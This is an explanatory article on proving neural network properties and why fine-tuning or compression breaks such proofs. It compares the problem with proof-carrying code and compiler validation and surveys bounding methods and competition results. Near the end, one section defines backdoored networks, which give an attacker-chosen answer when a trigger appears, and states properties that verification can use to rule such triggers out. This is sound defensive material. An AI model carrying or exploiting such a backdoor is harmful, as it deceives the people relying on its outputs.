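# Proving that neural networks stay safe when their weights change

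## What has to be proved, and why does a weight update undo the proof?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a neural network never does some precisely stated wrong thing. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure finds from examples. A proof about a network applies only to one particular list of weights, but developers keep changing the weights when they retrain networks to fix mistakes or add abilities, or compress them to save memory and time. Each change produces a new network that the old proof doesn't cover. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for ways to avoid starting the proof again each time.

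### Networks and weights

Most of this research concerns feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers with no loops. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, which also counts as a weight) and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Albarghouthi (2021) writes the weights as θ and the network as f_θ in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Once θ is fixed, f_θ is an ordinary mathematical function. For example, an image classifier takes in pixel intensities and returns one score per label, and its decision is the label with the highest score.

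Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two units, a and b:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = a + b

Its weights are the four coefficients inside the units, so θ = (1, −1, −1, 1). At most one of the two units can be above zero, so y is the distance between the inputs, which never exceeds 1.

Training usually starts with random weights θ and improves them in small steps. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired answers on a set of examples. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, to θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is the same process, starting from the weights of a finished network, often with new examples and a small learning rate. Any change to the weights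 can be written as θ′ = θ + u, where u is the update, in the notation of *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025).

### Properties and proofs

Albarghouthi points out that nobody can prove a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what recognising a cat is. Verification researchers instead prove narrower statements, called properties. A property says that every input satisfying a precondition must produce an output satisfying a postcondition. The oldest benchmark in the field is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties, given in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. For the small network,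 the property is that y ≤ 1.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample.

The property must hold for every one of infinitely many inputs, so testing the network on finitely many samples can't prove it. If the coefficient of x₁ in unit a of the small network were 1.51, the network would violate the property by outputting 1.51 on the input (1, 0). But all the violations would lie in a tiny region next to that corner, which a random input hits about once in 30,000 tries. A thousand random tests would all miss it 97% of the time.

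The original network has a two-line proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then b = 0 and a = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then a = 0 and b = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. In both cases y ≤ 1, which is below 1.5.

A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof or for a counterexample, typically by splitting the problem into cases and bounding the output in each. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Many practical tools give up completeness for speed. They enclose the possible outputs in a region that is easy to compute but somewhat too large. As Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering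 the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, this region may be too coarse to prove a property that holds.

Verifiers are also large programs with bugs, and an outsider may not want to trust their claims of proof. The usual remedy is to produce a certificate, which is data that lets someone else confirm the claim. A small program called a checker reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1001 and 385 is 77, and supplies the numbers 2 and −5 as a certificate. Without using any information about how the program found its answer, the checker confirms that 77 divides both 1001 and 385 and that 2 × 1001 − 5 × 385 = 77. Any common divisor of 1001 and 385 must divide the left-hand side of this equation,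 so it must also divide 77 and cannot be larger than 77.

For the small network, the certificate could be the two cases with their bounds. The checker would have to confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that each bound is right. Trust now depends entirely on the checker, so Komendantskaya (2025) insists in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that it be much simpler than the verifier and have strong guarantees of its own.

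### One weight changes

Now fine-tune the small network. A new training example asks for the output 1.5 on the input (1, 0), where the network currently returns 1. Take the loss to be the squared error, (y − 1.5)², and the learning rate to be 0.1. The gradient for the coefficient of x₁ in unit a is 2 × (1 − 1.5) × 1 = −1, so one step raises that coefficient from 1 to 1.1. The other three weights stay where they are, because x₂ is 0 and unit b is switched off at this input. The update is u = (0.1, 0, 0, 0), and the new network is

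y′ = ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property still holds, because the largest possible output is 1.1, at the input (1, 0). But the old proof no longer establishes this. Its first line was that a equals x₁ − x₂ and is therefore at most 1, and both statements are now false. Its second line, that a is 0 whenever x₁ < x₂, is also false now. For example, at (0.8, 0.85) unit a used to return 0, and it now returns 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03.

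The conclusion needs a new proof, with three cases instead of two. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 1.1x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.1. If x₁ < x₂ and unit a is off, the output is x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂ and unit a is on, the two units add up to 0.1x₁, which is at most 0.1.

If the coefficient had risen to 1.6, the old proof would have broken at the same two lines, and this time the property would have failed too. So neither the old proof nor its failure is evidence of whether the new network is safe. Even a small update can do large harm. In a chain of ten units that each multiply their input by a coefficient of 1, an input of 1 produces an output of 1. Raising every coefficient to 1.1 raises the output to 2.59.

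### Three aims after an update

The most direct goal is to prove that the new network has the same fixed property as the old one. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) ask whether a property that holds for f also holds for the modified network f′. This goal puts no other limit on what changes, so a network that returned 0 for every input would satisfy a property such as y ≤ 1.5.

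An engineer who compresses a network usually also wants the smaller network to behave like the original, although it will then keep the original's faults. Requiring the same decision on every possible input is too strict, because most possible images are noise, so Albarghouthi suggests comparing the networks only on inputs close to a chosen set of images. Cordeiro and colleagues list looser definitions of equivalence, in which the two outputs may differ by a small amount or only the predicted class has to match. The small network does well by the first of these, since its output is never below the old network's and never more than 0.1 above it. The property therefore still holds, because the old output was at most 1 and 1 + 0.1 is under 1.5. This argument works only if the old output was far enough below the limit to allow for the difference.

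Many updates, though, are supposed to change behaviour, but only where the developer intended. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) defines this aim for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. It calls the model in use the incumbent and its proposed replacement the candidate. Before training, the developer declares a scope, a set of inputs on which the update may change decisions. Leakage is the share of inputs outside that scope on which the candidate's decision differs from the incumbent's. Leakage matters in practice because regulators have begun to accept changes that a developer declares in advance.

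A limit on how many decisions an update may change cannot serve this aim. In one of Usama and Qadir's updates, the declared scope covered 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there, or 2.1% of all decisions. A 2% limit would reject this update even if it changed nothing outside the scope, and a looser limit would allow changes outside it. Accuracy scores don't reliably reveal such changes either. After a medical update, accuracy outside the scope rose by 1.1 points even though 9.9% of the decisions there changed.

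Such leakage seems to be normal. Some updates used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, to adapt a model to a domain or teach it a policy. Only about 7–36% of the decisions they changed were inside the declared scope. The update to the small network also leaked. Its single training example was in one corner of the input square, but the step changed the output on about 55% of the square.

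### Certifying weights, updates or outputs

Whatever the aim, what the certificate should cover is a separate choice. The proof that y ≤ 1.5 for the original network certifies weights. It holds for all inputs in the square but for only one θ, so it no longer applies when θ changes.

A certificate can instead cover an update. For example, the bound of 0.1 on the difference between the old and new outputs covers the step from θ to θ′. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a region of weights in advance, so that any update that stays inside the region is safe, whatever data or training method produced it. In the small network, the largest output equals the coefficient of x₁ in unit a when that coefficient is anywhere from 1 to 1.5, so one proof for that range would have covered the step to 1.1 in advance.

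The third option certifies a single output without examining the weights. The program for common divisors does this by giving evidence with each answer that the answer is correct. When the updated network returns 1.1 on the input (1, 0), a checker only has to compare 1.1 with the limit of 1.5. A weight update therefore can't make the checker out of date. However, the checker has to run on every output, someone has to decide what happens when it rejects one, and its result doesn't show whether the network will be safe on the next input. This option also works only where a checker can recognise a good output. That is easy when the check compares a number with a limit, but checking that a picture shows a cat means solving the network's original task again.

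### The cost of proving everything afresh

Running the verifier again after each update would show whether the network is still safe, but the verifier may not finish. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. The small network has two units. The image classifiers in one experiment by Das and colleagues have seven layers of 200 units, which allows up to 2¹⁴⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 422 digits. Good verifiers rule out most patterns in bulk, but deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one, or for ruling them all out, can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with just one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks*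 (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide.

In the field's annual competition, each task has one property, one network and one time limit. The property might be that a classifier's answer stays the same under tiny changes to one particular image. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a cap of six hours for each set of related tasks, which would allow 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem. If a developer spent those six hours proving something about 100 images, one fine-tuning step would void all 100 proofs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that a full re-evaluation also delays the release and may need data that the developer can no longer get.

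In 2020, Cheng and Yan gave an early description of this problem for self-driving cars. A car meets situations that its designers did not foresee, and engineers respond by fine-tuning the network, enlarging the set of inputs for which it has to be safe, or both. Either change can invalidate the earlier proof, and engineers then have to verify the network from scratch unless they can reuse part of that proof. Cheng and Yan knew of no earlier work on this problem. Their trial used a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. The verification tools of the time could not handle even this car's whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the image-processing ones.

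Three years later, the standard tools still had to start over after the slightest change, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives this as the reason developers still judge networks by their accuracy on test samples. It also draws a comparison with ordinary software, where researchers have long known how to reuse the proof of one version for the next. A programmer's change often touches a small part of a large program, so the proofs about the rest can remain valid, whereas a weight update usually shifts numbers across one or many layers at once.

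## How do proofs travel with ordinary code, and what do weights lack?

Two methods from the 1990s keep guarantees attached to ordinary programs. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. In translation validation, a tool checks each translation of a program from one language into another. Both methods look attractive for networks that keep changing, but they depend on features of code that weights don't have.

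### A proof shipped with the program

The kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls memory and hardware, sometimes has to run small programs supplied by applications. Such a program could crash the machine by writing to the wrong place in memory. A digital signature shows who supplied the program, but even a trusted supplier can make mistakes. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the supplier must prove that the program is safe.

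The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It states what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program (the precondition), how each instruction turns into a proof obligation, and which logical rules a proof may use. The supplier applies the policy to the program, obtains one logical formula, proves it and sends the proof along with the code. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes it. The program can then run any number of times without further checks.

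Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give a short example. A kernel keeps a table in which each entry is a tag, followed 8 bytes later by a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel puts the address of the tag in register r0, and this program adds 1 to the data word where that is allowed:

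```
1   r1 := r0 + 8
2   r0 := memory[r0 + 8]      (the data word)
3   r2 := memory[r1 - 8]      (the tag)
4   r0 := r0 + 1
5   if r2 = 0, go to 7
6   memory[r1] := r0
7   end
```

The obligations build up from the last line to the first. Line 6 writes to memory, so r1 must be writable. Line 5 skips that write when r2 is 0, which weakens the obligation to "if r2 is not 0, r1 is writable". Line 4 changes only r0, which the formula doesn't mention yet, so the formula stays as it is. Line 3 adds that r1 − 8 must be readable and replaces r2 by the word stored there. Line 2 adds that r0 + 8 must be readable, and line 1 replaces r1 by r0 + 8 throughout. The result has three parts, which must hold whenever the precondition does:

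- r0 + 8 is readable.
- (r0 + 8) − 8 is readable.
- If the word at (r0 + 8) − 8 is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

Since (r0 + 8) − 8 equals r0, the kernel has already guaranteed each part. The checker was about five pages of C code and confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

If someone deletes line 5 of the program, the formula becomes the claim that r0 + 8 is writable whatever the tag is. Nobody can prove that from the precondition, so the checker rejects the program. If someone instead changes line 4 so that it adds 2, the formula stays the same and the old proof still passes. The altered program may not do what the application needs, but it is just as safe for the kernel. In the small network of the previous section, by contrast, changing one constant from 1 to 1.1 broke both lines of the proof.

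Necula and Lee also tried the method on four packet filters, programs that select the network traffic an application should receive. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help, and checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than the usual kind, which a kernel interprets and checks while they run. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic, the most thoroughly timed filter had saved as much time as checking its proof took.

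These filters had no loops. Proving a program with loops safe requires an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula regarded finding invariants as the main difficulty. He doubted that proving finished programs safe in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped compilers would one day produce the proofs while they translated the code.

### Checking each translation

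A compiler translates the source code that people write into code a machine can run. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, propose checking each translation a compiler produces instead of proving that the compiler always translates correctly. They point out that such a proof would have to be redone after every revision of the compiler, which discourages people from improving it.

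Their example is a program in SIGNAL, a language for control systems. It reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns this into a loop in the language C. With clearer names, and with "previous" starting at 1, each pass does the following:

```
1   fresh := (previous <= 1)
2   if fresh, read input
3   if fresh, N := input; otherwise N := previous - 1
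4   write N
5   previous := N
```

The source program takes one step per output and the C program takes several, so partway through a pass the C variables may not match any state of the source program. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compare the two programs only when the C program is about to run line 5. On the first pass, N is then 3 and "previous" is 1. On the second, N is 2 and "previous" is 3. These are the values in the first two steps of the source program.

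To prove that this always works, we first show that the starting state of the C program corresponds to a permitted start of the source program. We then show that every step of the C program corresponds either to one permitted source step or to no step. By induction, every run of the C program matches some run of the source. An analyser either writes out this proof for a simple checker to verify or produces a run on which the two programs differ.

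No algorithm can find such a correspondence for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because they made "very strong assumptions" about how the two programs were related. They knew this compiler always produces a loop that works out conditions, reads inputs, computes outputs, writes them, and updates stored values, in that order.

The tool *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to LLVM, a compiler of 2.6 million lines used for C++, Rust and Swift, among other languages. It compares functions before and after LLVM optimises them. The new version must refine the old one, meaning that it may only do things the old one was allowed to do, but the two needn't be identical.

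*Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, illustrates this with division. One function returns x / y. A second returns 8888 if y is 0, and x / y otherwise. LLVM's rules allow any behavior from a program that divides by zero, including returning 8888, so Alive2 accepts the second function as a replacement for the first. It rejects the first as a replacement for the second and gives y = 0 as the counterexample, because the result there would change from 8888 to undefined.

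When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test programs, which LLVM normally passes, they found and reported 47 new bugs. Alive2 can miss errors because it follows loops for only a limited number of passes, and it leaves many cases undecided. While compiling the database program SQLite, LLVM made about 12,200 changes to functions that Alive2 could try to check. Alive2 confirmed 2,314 of them and found 38 violations. In over 7,500 cases the code used features that Alive2 didn't support, and most of the remaining checks ran out of time.

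### What weights lack

An instruction that writes to memory creates the same kind of proof obligation in every program, but the effect of a weight depends on the rest of the network. Raising the coefficient of x₁ in unit a of the small network to 1.6 lets the output exceed its limit of 1.5. If the output were 0.5a + b instead of a + b, the same change would be harmless, because the output would still never exceed 1.

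A network's instructions are multiplications, additions and comparisons, and fine-tuning changes only the constants they use. A proof that the program running the network never writes to forbidden memory would therefore still hold after any amount of fine-tuning, just as the kernel's proof still held after the change from adding 1 to adding 2. But that proof would not show whether y stays below 1.5.

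Even for instructions, agreeing on a meaning took work. LLVM's manual defines them in English, and Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible readings of how one instruction treats undefined values. Different parts of the compiler relied on different readings. The problem is worse for networks because ONNX, the file format that verifiers usually read, has no formal definition of its operations, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Engineers can write one, but it will define operations such as multiplication without explaining what a particular weight is for.

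Changes to code also tend to be local. In the SQLite experiment, Lopes and colleagues collected 3.9 million before-and-after pairs of functions, and only 0.3% of the pairs differed, so the rest needed no check. Gradient steps are rarely so local. The step in the small network changed a single weight only because its training example was a special case. A step based on two examples, one on each side of the line x₁ = x₂, would normally change all four weights.

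*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under common training methods, the training data does not affect the weights attached to an input that is 0 in every training example. Those weights keep their random starting values, apart from any uniform shrinking. This does not justify keeping part of a proof. A network trained to name the weekday of dates from 1900 to 2099 had separate inputs for the digits of other centuries, which were always 0 in training. On dates in those centuries it was right 7–15% of the time, where guessing would give 14%. And when fine-tuning leaves a weight unchanged, the network still combines its effect with those of weights that did change, so a bound that relied on the unchanged weight may still fail.

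A developer knows the exact formula that produced the new weights, but has no reason to expect any behaviour to stay the same. A compiler optimisation is supposed to preserve what the program means, so any forbidden difference is a bug that a tool can look for. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to change behaviour, and the usual loss measures only errors on the training examples, so the formula doesn't constrain what happens on other inputs. Compression is closer to compiling, and so is the work of machine-learning compilers, which rearrange a network's arithmetic without retraining it.

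The specification is the hardest thing to replace. The designer of the kernel could write down what "safe" meant in a line of logic, and for a compiler the source program itself is the specification. Networks that control machines sometimes come close to this, as with the aircraft collision network, for which engineers wrote nine properties. But people generally train a network because they cannot write down the rule they want it to follow. Cordeiro and colleagues add that in most cases nobody can even define precisely which inputs the network will receive in use, so verification researchers usually check only small regions around the training examples. For a chatbot, the property that matters might be that its answers are harmless, and no one has a formula for harmlessness that a checker could use.

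### What survives

Properties of networks can still be proved, because a stored network is a finite program that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on finite strings of bits. Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format called float32, which has about 1.07 billion values from 0 to 1. The small network therefore has about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all would show whether y ever exceeds 1.5. At a billion inputs per second this would take 36 years, so verifiers look for shorter proofs.

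A proof can also be divided where the network meets the rest of the program. Komendantskaya splits the safety proof for a program that contains a network into three lemmas. In one example, the network controls the brakes of a car following another car. The first lemma is that the network brakes with at least a fixed strength B whenever the gap is longer than the stopping distance, v²/2B, where v is the relative speed. The second is that any network with this property still gives the right commands after the program converts its inputs and outputs to physical units. The third is that any controller that gives those commands avoids a collision. Only the first lemma depends on the particular weights, so the other two still hold after an update.

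### Networks written from a specification

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied networks whose weights do come with a specification and a purpose. They gave a language model a small network of fixed shape and a rule in plain language, such as the checksum that detects mistyped card numbers. The model then wrote a Python program that set every weight, without training data or gradient steps.

Most of the resulting weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, and a weight's purpose is often clear. For example, internet routers send traffic according to the most specific matching rule in a routing table. In several of the networks, each rule has a weight of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of address bits the rule specifies, so the most specific match outweighs all the others combined.

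The certificates cover the arithmetic the computer actually performs, including rounding. Float32 stores every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly, but it rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Different machines may add the same terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs.

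Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition that rules out rounding in a network's float32 additions. If all the terms a unit adds are whole multiples of one small binary fraction, and the absolute values of these multiples sum to at most 2²⁴, then no addition in that unit rounds, whatever the order. If this holds for every unit and every allowed input, and no number gets too large or too small for the format, the float32 network computes exactly the same function as the network on paper. Running it on all allowed inputs is then a proof. The guarantee no longer holds if the hardware switches to a less precise format to save time.

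The network that does 8-bit arithmetic has only 327,680 possible inputs, and checking them all took 4.5 seconds. The checksum network has 10¹⁶ possible card numbers as inputs, too many to check individually, so the program reads the digits one at a time and merges all strings that have had the same effect so far. It finds 145 distinct states and finishes in a tenth of a second.

A network that computes shortest paths needs a different argument because it has to work on graphs of every size. A check of 17 million pairs of whole numbers, combined with an induction, shows that the network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it. On a path whose edges all have length 5, the first error should therefore come at the 820th edge, where the distance reaches 4,100, and it did. No errors had appeared in earlier tests on graphs of up to 200 nodes. With 16-bit numbers, the same network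 fails at the first edge.

The researchers examined 15 networks of this kind and certified 12 as exact on every input in a stated domain, taking about a minute of computing or less each. One of the 12, the weekday network, first needed a correction because the language model had written a 4 instead of a 5, so its answer for every date was one day off. A thirteenth network computes income tax to within $1.90, and the remaining two interpret noisy signals, for which there is no exact answer.

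They then generated 30 new specifications with random tables, so that the model could not have memorised the solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at each and was not allowed to run the network before submitting it. The researchers certified 25 of the 30 networks as exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were off by at most $0.11 when tested on every whole dollar up to $2 million, but the researchers could prove an error below $1 for only one of them. A smaller model with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules, and 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

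Networks of the same shapes did no better than chance on the card checksum after training on 10 million examples. On Sudoku, where the task is to recognise correctly filled grids, the trained networks got all 12,000 test grids right. That is strong evidence but not a proof, whereas the certificate for the written Sudoku network covers all 9⁸¹ ways of filling the grid.

The experiment that comes closest to an update changed one weight at a time. The certification method determined in every case whether the altered network was still exact, while testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that broke a network. But the method started a new proof for each altered network instead of reusing the old one, and doing so was practical only because the networks were so simple.

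Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, or any network for a task without an exact specification. They also warn that a network can be certified against a mistaken specification, such as an outdated tax table, just as easily as against a correct one. When a task can be specified exactly, an ordinary program is usually simpler than a network. They think written networks are useful mainly where a device accepts only networks, or where an exact part has to fit inside a larger trained model.

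Fine-tuning would also remove much of what makes these certificates easy to produce. On the input (1, 1), unit a of the small network originally adds 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. The fine-tuning step changed the coefficient 1 to 1.1, which float32 stores as 9,227,469/2²³. Written as multiples of 1/2²³, the two terms now have absolute values that sum to 17,616,077, which exceeds the limit of 2²⁴, so the condition no longer rules out rounding. For such weights, the researchers instead bound the total rounding error, as they did for the tax networks. This proves that the output lies within some margin of the right answer, but not that it is exact.

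## Which properties of a trained network can be proved?

Nearly all current verifiers compute bounds on the network's output and, if the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. How well this works depends on the property, the type of network and how its developers trained it.

### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It replaces every number in the network with a range and pushes the ranges through the layers one at a time. In the small network of the first section, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1, so the output y = a + b must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5. An output of 2 would require a = 1 and b = 1 on the same input, but at least one of the two units is always off. The method can't detect this because it tracks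 each unit's range separately.

Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. If the sum z inside a unit can be anything from l (below 0) to u (above 0), then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Both units of the small network have l = −1 and u = 1, so a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property in one pass.

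A verifier also needs lower bounds on units, for example when a later layer subtracts them. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), but the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. Its upper bound is x with α = 0 and 1 − x with α = 1, and both of these can reach 1. With α = ½, the upper bound is ½ everywhere, which equals the expression's true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can.

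A verifier can also enclose the possible values in a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus several directions, where a point may move up to a fixed amount along each direction. The inputs of the small network become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ range from −1 to 1. Both units are then expressed in the same ε₁ and ε₂, so the verifier can again cancel the terms they share. Zonotopes represent addition and multiplication by weights exactly. They also represent a ReLU exactly if its input can't change sign, and approximate it otherwise.

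### Splitting into cases

Approximation errors accumulate in deeper networks, so even good linear bounds may fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases. For the small network, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the two cases of the first section's proof, and plain intervals are enough to show that y ≤ 1 in each.

In general, the verifier picks a unit whose sign is still undecided, considers "on" and "off" separately, and computes new bounds for each case. It drops every case in which the bounds already prove the property and splits the others again. Once every unit in a case has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function there, and a linear-programming solver can settle that case exactly. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, although the number of cases can double with each split. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the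 input region instead often works better. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that uses the condition behind each split, such as "this unit is off", when computing the linear bounds.

Memory is also a practical limit, because standard implementations keep all the weights and bound coefficients on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to spread the weights and coefficients across several processors.

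### Kinds of property

Robustness around one input is the property that researchers have studied most. For a classifier f, an image x̂ and a radius ε, it states:

for every x with |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f(x) and f(x̂) have the same label.

A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel intensity change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The proof covers infinitely many altered images, all close to x̂. It doesn't cover photographs outside that radius or show that the label is right.

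Rules for controllers cover regions that engineers choose for their physical meaning. They have the form:

for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u, the output f(x) satisfies Q.

The aircraft collision system from the first section, ACAS Xu, takes in five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories and gives the one with the lowest score. The rule about "clear of conflict" becomes a requirement that this advisory never has the lowest score in a certain box of inputs. A proof covers every encounter in that box, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. But it covers only one piece of advice at a time, so it doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice for a minute will avoid a collision.

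A safety certificate for a control loop does cover what happens over time. It is a function V, often itself a neural network, that marks a set of states as safe to be in. If F(s) is the state that follows s under the controller, V must meet two conditions for every state s in the whole bounded state space:

if V(s) ≤ 0, then s breaks no safety constraint;
if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(F(s)) ≤ 0.

By induction, a system that starts with V ≤ 0 stays safe forever, so V serves the same purpose as the loop invariants that Necula found so hard to obtain for ordinary code. A related certificate, a Lyapunov function, must decrease at every step (V(F(s)) < V(s)), which drives the system towards a resting point. These proofs depend on F modelling the system accurately. In one competition benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, F is a small network trained to imitate a drone. The proof therefore holds for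 the network, and an engineer still has to bound how far the real drone departs from it.

Fairness compares two inputs:

for every x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, f(x) = f(x′).

To prove that changing the gender input never changes a network's output, a verifier can run two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. The proof covers all inputs, but the network could still infer gender from something else, such as a first name. Text has no single input number for gender that a verifier could change. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness and robustness to synonyms in language models.

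Robustness can also be defined over all inputs, so that any two inputs within ε of each other must have outputs within δ. The small network satisfies this with δ = 2ε, because moving each input by at most ε changes y by at most 2ε. But a classifier that uses more than one label cannot keep the same label within ε of every input, because some inputs lie next to a boundary between labels. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore describe a weaker property that allows the label to change only close to such a boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

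The last kind of property concerns backdoors. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in one corner of an image, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. To rule this out, someone first has to declare a class T of triggers, for example every possible pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in that corner. For a target label c and a set X of test images, the property is:

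for every trigger t in T, there is an image x in X such that f(x with t added) ≠ c.

This property rules out any trigger in T that works on every image in X. A stronger version requires every image in X to keep its label under every trigger in T. Both versions cover all triggers in T, but only for the finite set of images X, and they don't rule out triggers whose shape or position differs from those in T.

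### What verifiers managed in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers, up from seven the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its two developers had an AI system, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

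About half of the tasks were easy enough for a deliberately simple tool, which decided 1,551 of them by searching for counterexamples and then computing linear bounds without any splitting. The overall success rate of 94% is also not the chance of verifying an arbitrary network, because the people who proposed the tasks chose networks and time limits that seemed feasible, and a set of tasks entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. However, some proposers made their sets harder by removing the cases that basic linear bounds could already prove.

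The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | What has to hold | Weights | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | Lyapunov condition | 275 | 6 |
| Control-loop certificates | both safety conditions | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Sentence classifier | same class after rewording | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | rules for advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
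| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | obstacle appears at the requested distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | robustness | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some VGG16 tasks let only one pixel change, and the image generator has five inputs. If the input region is small enough, most units stay on or stay off throughout it, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. ACAS Xu is much smaller, but some checks took days when researchers introduced its properties in 2017, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

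Training also makes a large difference. In certified training, developers add a term based on interval bounds to the loss, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a 1,000-second limit per image. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

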